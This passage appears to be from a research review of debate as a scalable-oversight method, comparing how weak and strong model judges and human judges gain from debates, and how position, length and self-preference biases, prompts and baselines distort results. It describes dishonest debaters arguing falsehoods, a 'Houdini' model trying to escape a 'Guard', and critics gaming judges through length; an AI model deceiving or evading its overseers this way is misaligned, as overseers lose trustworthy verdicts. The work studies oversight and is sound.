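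score after debate = J + u(C − J)

and debate's advantage over the no-speech baseline is u(C − J). A better judge has a smaller C − J but may have a larger u, because it can follow more of the critic's arguments. The advantage is largest when neither is close to zero. These invented figures use a critic that scores 90:

| Judge | Score with no speeches | Share picked up | Score after debate | Advantage |
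|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55 | 10% | 58.5 | 3.5 |
| Middling | 70 | 80% | 86 | 16 |
| Strong | 85 | 90% | 89.5 | 4.5 |

The five pairings do not directly test the weak end of this curve, because the two judges that gained nothing also had critics that could give them little or no new information. "Weak" also does not mean bad at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles but gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

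*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different protocol to test two very weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on very hard exam questions. Two stronger models disagreed on each question, with exactly one of them right, and each model defended its answer. After these debates, the judges were right 49% of the time on average, no better than guessing between the two answers. When the models made their cases without seeing each other's arguments, the average was 57%. Gemma did better with debate than with the separate cases in one of six comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini did in three.

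Jiang and colleagues also added GPT-4 as a judge and compared debate with a cooperative protocol, in which the two models look for the source of their disagreement and can change their answers. The cooperative protocol was about 6 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about 3 to 4 points worse for the stronger ones. This suggests that stronger judges benefit more from an argument between opponents. But the comparison does not show how much debate helped any of the judges, because it was with another protocol and not with the judge alone.

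Google DeepMind's 2024 results also fit this curve. On questions with no hidden text, debate helped only one of the two mid-strength judges and none of the others.

The negative results that Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 also came from weaker models, with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B as judges. On programming problems with two proposers, debate changed 21% of the verdicts that GPT-5-nano had given after seeing only the solutions, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Consultancy changed fewer than 5%. Elasky and Nakasako blamed the judges' limited ability. A later study got better results with stronger models, which fits this explanation, but it also changed the protocol and replaced the faulty coding tests.

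### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* seems to conflict with the larger-judge test. It projects that oversight will fail more often as the gap between judge and debaters widens, while the test found that a wider gap made debate more useful.

The 2025 paper by a team at MIT treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Each model has a general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and a separate rating for its skill in each role. The team assumed that as a model's general Elo increases, its skill in a role stays flat until it can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once it has mastered the game.

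The team used lines fitted to their results to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's. They allowed oversight in stages, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Debate had the highest estimate, at 51.7%, compared with 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. But a judge can win half its debates by guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so an estimate of 51.7% means that the judge learned almost nothing from the debate.

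The estimate is also uncertain because each dataset contributed only 20 questions and the models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were close to 400 points apart. More capable judges improved on TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but hardly at all on BoolQ.

The two findings are compatible because they are about different quantities. The MIT team estimated how often the judge is right after a debate, and Elasky and colleagues measured how much better the judge does than it would have without debate. In the invented figures above, the score after debate rises steadily from 58.5 to 89.5 as the judge improves, while the advantage rises from 3.5 to 16 and then falls to 4.5. Debate can be most useful to a judge that is still wrong fairly often. A developer needs to know the advantage to decide whether debate is worth using, and the score after debate to decide whether the verdicts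 are safe to rely on.

The score after debate hardly changed when Elasky's team replaced the judge, but in the MIT experiments it depended heavily on the judge. The design of the debates probably explains the difference. A critic that chooses its own side gives the judge a verdict it can adopt, so even a fairly weak judge can score almost as well as the critic. When two debaters must defend opposite answers, one of them is always wrong, and the judge has to work out which. If this explanation is right, results with weak judges will look better in proposer-and-critic debates than in assigned debates, as long as the critic is honest. Nobody has tested this by running both protocols with the same judges and problems.

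### Limits of the evidence

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. Both puzzle pairings gained from debate and two of the three code pairings did not, but the puzzle pairings also used the most capable models, so either the task or the models' ability could explain the difference.

In June 2026 the team added mathematics results, which provide a little more evidence because they test the same models on another task. Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by 6.4 points for gpt-oss, which had gained nothing from debate on code. The smaller Qwen pairing again showed no clear effect. So whether debate helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

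Debate's measured advantage depends heavily on the baseline, however. Against a baseline in which the judge saw the solution but no speeches, the advantage was 4.9 points for the larger Qwen pairing, roughly zero for gpt-oss, and −5.0 for the smaller Qwen pairing. Much of the apparent gain on mathematics arose because the proposer's one-sided speeches made the judge worse. The gains of the three successful pairings on code and puzzles did not arise this way, since adding only the critic's opening statement to the solution raised the score by 14 to 18.5 points.

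Mathematics may also be a poor test of whether judges can use a critique, because a correct final answer can rest on faulty reasoning. A critic that correctly attacks the reasoning can then lead the judge to reject a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues found correct answers with faulty reasoning even on recent olympiad problems, and suggested marking individual steps instead of the final answer.

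The judge in every pairing came from the same model family as the debaters. A judge may find arguments from a related model easier to follow, which would exaggerate the benefit of debate. It may also share the critic's blind spots, which would hide some of the benefit a critic from another family could bring. The team considered shared blind spots more likely to matter and said it would test mixed families, but its June update still included only same-family pairings.

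To isolate the effect of the judge's ability, an experiment would need to keep the debaters and the task fixed and use judges of widely varying ability. Carro and colleagues kept the debater fixed and compared human judges with weaker AI models.

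## Debates that help human judges but not model judges

Carro and colleagues found that people became more accurate after reading a debate, while most model judges did not. Their paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2026, covers 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. But before the debate, people did no better than guessing, while the strongest models already answered most questions correctly. When prompts brought the models' initial accuracy near chance too, two of the five commercial models improved about as much as people did.

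### The questions

The team wrote 100 questions, 10 on each of 10 technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Each topic had a true general belief and a false one, and each question offered a true statement that fit the true belief and a false statement that fit the false one. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic airliners in the 1970s. In fact, it banned supersonic passenger flights.

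Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. They had no hidden text to quote, and each had to argue from the general belief behind its statement. In the aircraft debate, one side pointed to Concorde's commercial service and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has heard of Concorde can easily reject that reply. Requiring debaters to argue from the general belief probably helped judges, because it forced the dishonest debater to defend a bigger falsehood than it needed to.

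Each person judged one question. They stated their general belief, chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The first choice serves as the direct-answer baseline. Its accuracy should be near 50%, because about half the people held the false general belief.

### How much people gained

Three groups read a debate on the question they were answering. Two of them later discussed it, but the scores here are from before the discussion.

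| What people read | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 |

The main result, a 16-point gain, is the only one of the three gains that is significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). The group with that gain started about 10 points below the others, probably by chance. Many people were partly guessing, and a group with unlucky first guesses will tend to improve when asked again.

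Combining the three groups gives a better estimate. Of 324 people, 58 switched to the correct answer and 25 switched away from it. Accuracy therefore rose by 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16, which is good evidence that the debates helped. The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The change in accuracy was about 13 points better with debate than with consultancy, but with only 80 people in consultancy, the interval runs from −3 to +28.

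In the headline group, people with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and those with the true belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, which is possible, but their experiment does not establish it. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They scored 50.6% on the first and 58.4% on the second. The second score is not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction, about 0.14 before). It is close to the headline group's 57.6%, but the interval for the difference between the two runs from −15 to +13 points.

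### Models that already knew the answers

The next table shows results for commercial models that judged without an induced belief. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how often each judge corrected a wrong first answer or abandoned a right one.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, headline group | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
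| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Only GPT-5.2's change is significant (p = .044), although Claude Sonnet 4's decline is close (p = .068). Yet three of the five models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did, and none abandoned right answers more often than people did. The shares of errors corrected are rough estimates, because each model made only 14 to 30 errors before the debate.

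The effect of these rates on a judge's score depends strongly on the judge's starting accuracy, because a judge can correct only wrong first answers and abandon only right ones. With the headline group's rates, a judge starting at 41% gains 16 points, but one starting at 85% loses about 4. This is only an illustration, since people who started at 85% would probably abandon fewer right answers. Still, it shows that people can gain from debates while models lose, even if people don't make better use of them.

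Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the capability gap was also narrow for these judges. This matters because Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at marking answers.

Another possible cause is the wording of the prompts. The first prompt asked which statement was correct. The printed prompt for a single judge's final decision tells the judge to rely only on its earlier belief and the arguments, not on general knowledge. If the judges in the table received that instruction, they were told to set aside the knowledge behind their high first scores. Human judges had no equivalent instruction, though they had agreed not to look anything up.

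Among small open models, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, although only Gemma's decline is significant. A high starting score or a narrow gap between debater and judge can't explain these results, because these models had more errors to correct and a much stronger debater to help them. Most of their losses came from debates in which the false side appeared first, an order bias that the next section covers.

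### Models told what to believe

To give the models more room to improve, Carro and colleagues prompted each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. Every model then started near 50% overall.

| Judge | All judges | Given the false belief | Given the true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% → 60.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% |
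| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% → 53.8% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained 10 and 7 points overall. Both gains are significant and similar to the combined gain for people, so the claim in the paper's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate is too broad.

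An assigned belief is also a poor substitute for one a person holds. The prompt told the model to answer "authentically from this perspective", while a later prompt allowed it to change its mind if the debate was convincing enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its errors when it had no assigned belief, but became less accurate after the debate when told to hold the false belief. Its ability was the same in both cases, so the drop in accuracy probably reflects how it followed the prompt.

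In the experiment that put each person in a discussion with two models, one model had the true belief and the other the false one. After both people and models had read the debate, but before the discussion, the models' average accuracy rose by about 13 points, from 53% to 66%, while people's rose by 4 points.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and accuracy with votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The votes were individual decisions from the earlier experiments, so this is not a separate replication. Discussion among people increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

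None of the voting methods significantly improved the accuracy of model panels, and seven judges did no better than three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that had started with a correct majority changed their answer. In panels of seven that mixed different models and demographic profiles, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The design does not separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing profiles.

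### COVID-19 and climate claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited as judges 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a specific claim was true, such as that cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The debaters could cite web pages that the judges did not see, and the judges could ask questions.

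Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained 7 points from debate, but mainstream judges lost 7 from consultancy while sceptics gained 5. The difference between the sceptics' two gains could be due to chance. The two groups started with almost the same accuracy (64.2% for mainstream judges and 62.0% for sceptics), so their general views had little effect on how well they judged these claims.

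The study may overstate debate's advantage over consultancy, because the debates took place after the consultancies and the team chose 51 of the original 68 judges for them, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. This matters less for the judges' improvement from before to after the debate, which compares the same people. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

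The two studies largely agree about human judges. People became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy, which also left them overconfident. They switched from right to wrong answers less often after debate, too. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 4% of the headline group did so after debate and 23% after consultancy. For mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study, the figures were 9% and 23%.

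The model results are harder to compare. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for every type of model judge, whereas Carro and colleagues found no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model they tested under both protocols. But Carro and colleagues' main claim about models uses a different baseline, the judge's own first answer.

### Models as stand-ins for people

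Testing people is slow and expensive, so many debate experiments use model judges instead. Kenton and colleagues called the judges in their 2024 study "stand-ins for human judges." Rahman and colleagues tried to make the substitution more realistic by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19.

With these personas, GPT-4o scored 78.5% after debates in which the debaters also knew the persona. People scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues consider the higher score promising for supervision. However, the personas made the model a worse imitation of people, because it had already matched their average accuracy without them.

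A model judge can also match the human average without matching individual decisions. After debates, the plain model agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time and the persona model 66.1%. Rahman and colleagues compare these rates with 50%, but two unrelated judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of claims (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). For the persona model, the figure is about 61%. The models therefore agreed with the human judge only 5 to 10 percentage points more often than expected from accuracy alone.

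Research on persuasion outside debate also finds that models and people change their beliefs differently. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people for their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, and had six models simulate each person. Giving the models personas had no consistent effect. When the models knew a person's real starting opinion, five of the six predicted final opinions without a significant bias in either direction, but they could not produce realistic starting opinions themselves. They also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also reports differences between models and people, and finds that larger models are not always closer to people.

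*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models' ratings of the quality of debate speeches agreed with human ratings as well as people's ratings agreed with one another. This does not show that the same speeches would change the models' judgments on the debated question in the same way as people's.

No simple correction would turn model results into human ones. In the study by Pohl's team, models changed their views more often than people did. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 25% of the people in the headline group changed their answers after a debate, compared with 3% to 12% for commercial models with no assigned belief. One study used a five-point scale and the other a choice between two statements, but the models' prior knowledge probably matters as well.

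Model judges are most useful as substitutes for people when they lack the same information. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where neither kind of judge could read the story, debate improved on direct answering equally for people and models, although its advantage over consultancy was larger for models. For factual questions, researchers could use events that happened after the judge model's training, so that it is as uninformed as a person without having to pretend. Having a small group of people judge the same debates would then show whether people and models correct wrong answers and abandon right ones at similar rates.

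## Position, length and self-preference biases in model judges

Model judges can favour an answer because of where it appears, how long the argument for it is, or which model wrote the argument. This bias makes debate look more useful than it is when the favoured side is usually right, and useless or even harmful when that side is usually wrong. Most standard controls only spread the bias evenly over both sides, so the judge is still biased and still makes poor use of good arguments.

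### Position

Suppose a judge knows nothing about the questions and learns nothing from the debates, but picks the first answer 70% of the time. If the experimenters always list the correct answer first, the judge scores 70%, and debate seems to beat guessing by 20 points. If they always list it second, the judge scores 30%. If the judge sees every debate in both orders, it averages 50%, the same as guessing.

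Experimenters sometimes present the answers in a fixed order. According to Kenton and colleagues, when Khan's team judged debates in a single order, the correct answer always came first. Khan's main results avoid this problem because they use both orders. Kenton's team also found that judges often had a stronger position bias in debate than under other protocols, so subtracting a baseline score would not cancel the bias.

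Swapping the order of the answers corrects the average but does not restore the accuracy lost to the bias. Without position bias, the judge in the next table would be right 70% of the time, or odds of 7 to 3. A bias towards the first answer multiplies those odds by a factor when the correct answer comes first and divides them by the same factor when it comes second.

| How often the judge would pick the first answer if it knew nothing | Score, correct answer first | Score, correct answer second | Average |
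|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% | 21% | 58% |

With the strongest bias, a debate that should have raised the judge 20 points above guessing raises it by only 8, even after swapping.

Khan and colleagues recommend judging each debate twice, which doubles the cost. Kenton's team found that randomizing whether the correct answer came first gave about the same average accuracy, with slightly more variance. Researchers who judge twice must also decide how to score conflicting verdicts. Averaging them gives the judge half credit. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested a rule that records a tie instead, which counts as an error whenever one answer is better. If its two verdicts were independent, the uninformed judge would score 21% under this rule (0.7 × 0.3) instead of 50%.

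Position in the prompt is also easy to confuse with labels and speaking order. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 judge 1,300 debates between people on debate.org. It favoured the side listed second in the prompt, the label "B" over "A", and the side that spoke last. The last speaker had won the audience vote in exactly half of these debates, but GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker in 64%. In a larger, unbalanced sample, a rule that always picked the last speaker agreed with the audience 67.5% of the time, so this bias could be mistaken for good judgment. GPT-4 favoured later speakers even more strongly in *Debatrix* (2024), which used debates between four teams. It gave all 66 of its verdicts to the two teams in the closing half, 56 of them to the last team.

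Speaking last matters most in sequential debates, where the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying. Experimenters cannot swap the speeches afterwards, because the replies would no longer make sense. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this format on 145 questions with no correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Four models debated one another in six pairings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. With 290 debates per pairing, an unbiased judge would choose the second speaker about 145 times, and around 162 wins would be statistically significant. The second speaker passed that threshold in five of the six pairings.

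Speaking last may not be the only reason the second speaker had an advantage. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with that model's own views. First speakers often switched to the side such a judge would prefer. But the real judge had no such persona, so the second speaker often got the side that the models, and perhaps the judge, found more reasonable. The same paper reports that debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. The judge also tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of who argued it, with 86% agreement across repeated sequential debates. Assigning sides at random would isolate the effect of speaking last.

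Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debates. Judges could still be biased towards the last speaker, because that bias would largely cancel out of average accuracy when the correct side speaks last half the time.

Other judges seem to favour whichever side speaks first. The small open models in the 2026 experiment on unfamiliar technologies lost accuracy mostly in debates that opened with the false side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found a similar pattern in 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. These judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so the two stories whose debates opened with the true side may have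 been easier.

Newer models may have less position bias, but the result depends on the test. Soumik showed five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position, but the judges could declare a tie, which is an easy decision when the answers are identical. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used pairs of different answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of varying ability, and on 25% when they all came from one model. Debates between copies of one model probably resemble the harder, single-model pairs. Inconsistent verdicts don't necessarily show position bias, since a judge that tosses a coin changes half its verdicts when the order changes without favouring either position.

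### Length

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer arguments regardless of their merit. Khan and colleagues found that rewriting arguments in response to critiques raised their debaters' win rates, but the new arguments were much longer, so the team could not tell whether they were also better. In a separate tournament, they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and Elo ratings rose with length. Some of that rise may be legitimate, since a longer argument has room for more evidence.

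Within a debate, length bias helps whichever side writes more. If honest debaters write more because they have more evidence to quote, the judge's accuracy rises partly because of the bias. If dishonest debaters write more, the bias can cancel or reverse a real benefit of debate.

Differences in transcript length can also bias comparisons between protocols. Two debaters who each write 150 words in each of three rounds give the judge 900 words, but one consultant with the same limit gives only 450. Debate could then beat consultancy because the judge saw more of the story. Khan's team therefore allowed consultants 300 words per turn, which made the two transcripts equally long. When they first tried this with human judges, on 16 questions, debate still beat consultancy.

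If debate and consultancy transcripts have the same total length, each of the consultant's speeches is twice as long as a debater's. If longer speeches are more convincing whatever their merit, the judge will accept more of the consultant's wrong answers, which weakens the consultancy baseline. Two debaters with the same limit gain equally from the bias. Matching the length of speeches instead avoids this problem but gives the judge more information in debate than in consultancy. Running consultancy at both lengths would show how much the choice affects the results.

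Researchers usually control for length by enforcing a strict word limit, because models do not reliably follow a requested length. Khan's team asked for 100 words and discarded arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. That range still lets one side write twice as much as the other, and a strict limit may cut short an argument that needs more words. Without a limit, a critic in training may learn to win by writing more, as a later section describes.

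A word limit chosen for one judge may also be wrong for another. Soumik gave judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are compatible with no bias. Word limits also don't address formatting, and four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content.

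People may have a length bias too. In the detective-story study, making one side wordier moved verdicts towards it by 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. The wordier version also contained an extra supporting reason, so length alone may not have caused the shift.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own writing or that of related models. When copies of one model argue both sides, as in most debate experiments, this bias should not help either side. It can still affect comparisons with consultancy, because a judge that overrates a related consultant's arguments will accept more of its wrong answers, which makes debate look better.

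Self-preference can also hide a link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy. If this bias raises a debater's Elo ratings equally for arguing for correct and wrong answers, the debater looks more skilled but the judge is no more accurate.

Self-preference may have affected the 2024 GSM8K test, which found no link between skill and accuracy on school mathematics. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Llama 2 7B judge favoured Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. Self-preference cannot explain the whole ranking, however, because the GPT-4o judge ranked GPT-4o fifth out of seven.

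Familiarity could produce this pattern if a judge is more easily persuaded by text that resembles its own, and shared errors could produce it if a judge misses mistakes that it would also have made. Shared errors seem less likely in this test because the researchers had prepared the wrong answers and false proofs in advance, although debaters could still add mistakes of their own. The rankings alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but researchers could do so by splitting the verdicts by judge, debater and correctness. Familiarity should make a judge accept more of a related model's answers whether they are right or wrong, while shared errors should mostly affect the wrong ones.

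Research outside debate suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with other models' outputs that were about as predictable to the judges. For the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

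A strong judge may also appear to favor its own answers because they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's scores with more reliable "gold" judgments of the same answers. Debate experiments already have an answer key, which shows whether the judge sided with a related model when that model was wrong, but not which debater argued better.

Using judges from several model families is a common safeguard. When Khan's team did this, the rankings changed, but judges showed no clear preference for debaters built on the same model. Kenton's team suspected family preference because its Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not, so the Llama rankings in the GSM8K test may have another cause. A judge from a different family may also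 be biased. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that judges give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and warns that excluding the judge from the models it rates is not enough.

### What changes when the judge changes

In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined what happens when researchers replace a judge but keep the answers it has to assess. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Most of the tests asked the judge to choose the better of two answers, as a debate judge does, but without debaters. These are the accuracy scores for the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges:

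| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (one answer is better, the other looks appealing) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical support answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger judge was 21 points better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. Its lower score on Judge's Verdict could be due to chance. On the datasets with pairs of answers, successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of those differences was significant.

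More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers changed. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts and the MiniMax judges changed 11.7% to 14.7%. The correlation between accuracy and this flip rate was −0.957, but it comes from eight judges in two families on one dataset. Some of it is also arithmetic. Whenever a judge flips, one of its two verdicts is wrong, so

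highest possible accuracy, averaged over both orders = 100% − (flip rate / 2)

A very accurate judge therefore cannot flip often. By the same formula, if every flip favoured the first answer, always listing the correct answer first would raise a judge's score by half its flip rate. That is 16 points for Qwen3-1.7B and about 7 for MiniMax-M2.7, the newest MiniMax judge. A 7-point rise could not account for Khan's 28-point gain over direct answering, but it is larger than many reported differences between protocols. Experimenters need to balance the answer order even with a strong judge.

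Length bias followed the same pattern. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with a stock phrase, the measured bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

Combining several verdicts from one judge helped little. A jury of five Qwen3-1.7B verdicts scored 48.2% on LLMBar, compared with 46.3% for one. This is a poor test of juries, because majority voting lowers accuracy when independent judges are usually wrong. Better evidence is the correlation between errors, which on LLMBar was at least 0.94 within Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 within MiniMax juries. Five independent judges who were each right 70% of the time would reach 84% by majority vote, but judges who make the same mistakes gain almost nothing. Mixed juries also did worse than independent voting would predict. Feng and colleagues found that panels of different models were slightly more consistent than their best member.

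The largest changes came from the audit's "structured debate", in which two judges exchange views for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B was paired with a much stronger model, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs from the same family, or of two strong models, gained only 0.5 to 5 points. Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% with GLM-5.1, which scored 90.0% alone, so the weaker judge may simply have adopted its partner's verdicts.

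Some of the gain may be an artifact of how the software recorded verdicts. If it could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded "A", and a readable verdict in a later round could then count as an improvement. Yang and colleagues had not saved the raw responses, so they could not tell how often this happened, and they do not treat the gains as evidence that discussion helps.

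## Prompts, baselines and metrics that change the verdict on debate

In one case, rewording the judge's instructions cut debate's measured advantage roughly in half, although the judge, debaters and speeches were the same. The choice of baseline can matter even more, because the same transcripts can show debate doing better or worse than consultancy. Some scoring rules give different scores to two judges who are both guessing.

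### The judge's instructions

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 14.0 points higher (0.140 macro-F1) on programming problems with debate than with open consultancy. The prompt instructed the judge to work through an example before deciding, to treat the proposer's defence of its solution as biased, to reject a solution only after finding an input on which it failed, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

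Elasky and colleagues began to doubt this advice after reading debates in which the proposer and the critic both considered a solution correct. In some, the judge accepted the solution after the critic's opening statement but rejected it after the full debate, often because the judge had invented a counterexample with faulty arithmetic. They removed all four pieces of advice and had the judge mark the same transcripts again, then did the same with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge.

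| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| 35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| 122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| 122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

Debate's score hardly changed. With the smaller judge, its advantage shrank because consultancy's score rose by 8 points. With only the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the same debates would have produced a null result.

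Elasky and colleagues suggest that, without a critic, the sceptical advice led the smaller judge to overrule correct proposers. They had not given the critic equally sceptical instructions, so part of the original gap came from the difference in prompts. They treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pairing.

The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's score by 5.5 points after debate and 2.4 points after consultancy. Debate had no significant advantage with this judge under either prompt. Some of the drop was due to formatting, because the share of debate verdicts the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. The team did not repeat the visual puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the advantages of 14 and 16 points there were measured with only one judge prompt.

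Other changes to a prompt matter less. When Kenton and colleagues added six worked examples to their judges' prompts, accuracy did not improve significantly. Still, a comparison is fairer if experimenters choose the best prompt for each protocol on one set of questions and then test the protocols on another.

### Who chooses the consultant's answer

Assigned consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider beating it roughly equivalent to showing that a judge does better hearing both sides than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time.

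Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers that a consultant defends and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. In assigned consultancy, where the consultant defends the correct answer half the time, the judge scores (90 + 40)/2 = 65%. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer, the judge scores 0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 40 = 82% if the consultant is right 84% of the time. A debate score of 75% would be 10 points better than assigned consultancy and 7 points worse than open consultancy.

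Kenton and colleagues found this kind of reversal on questions with a hidden text, where debate beat assigned consultancy but lost to open consultancy. Both consultancy scores came from the same transcripts. Judges rejected wrong answers less often in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, probably because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average.

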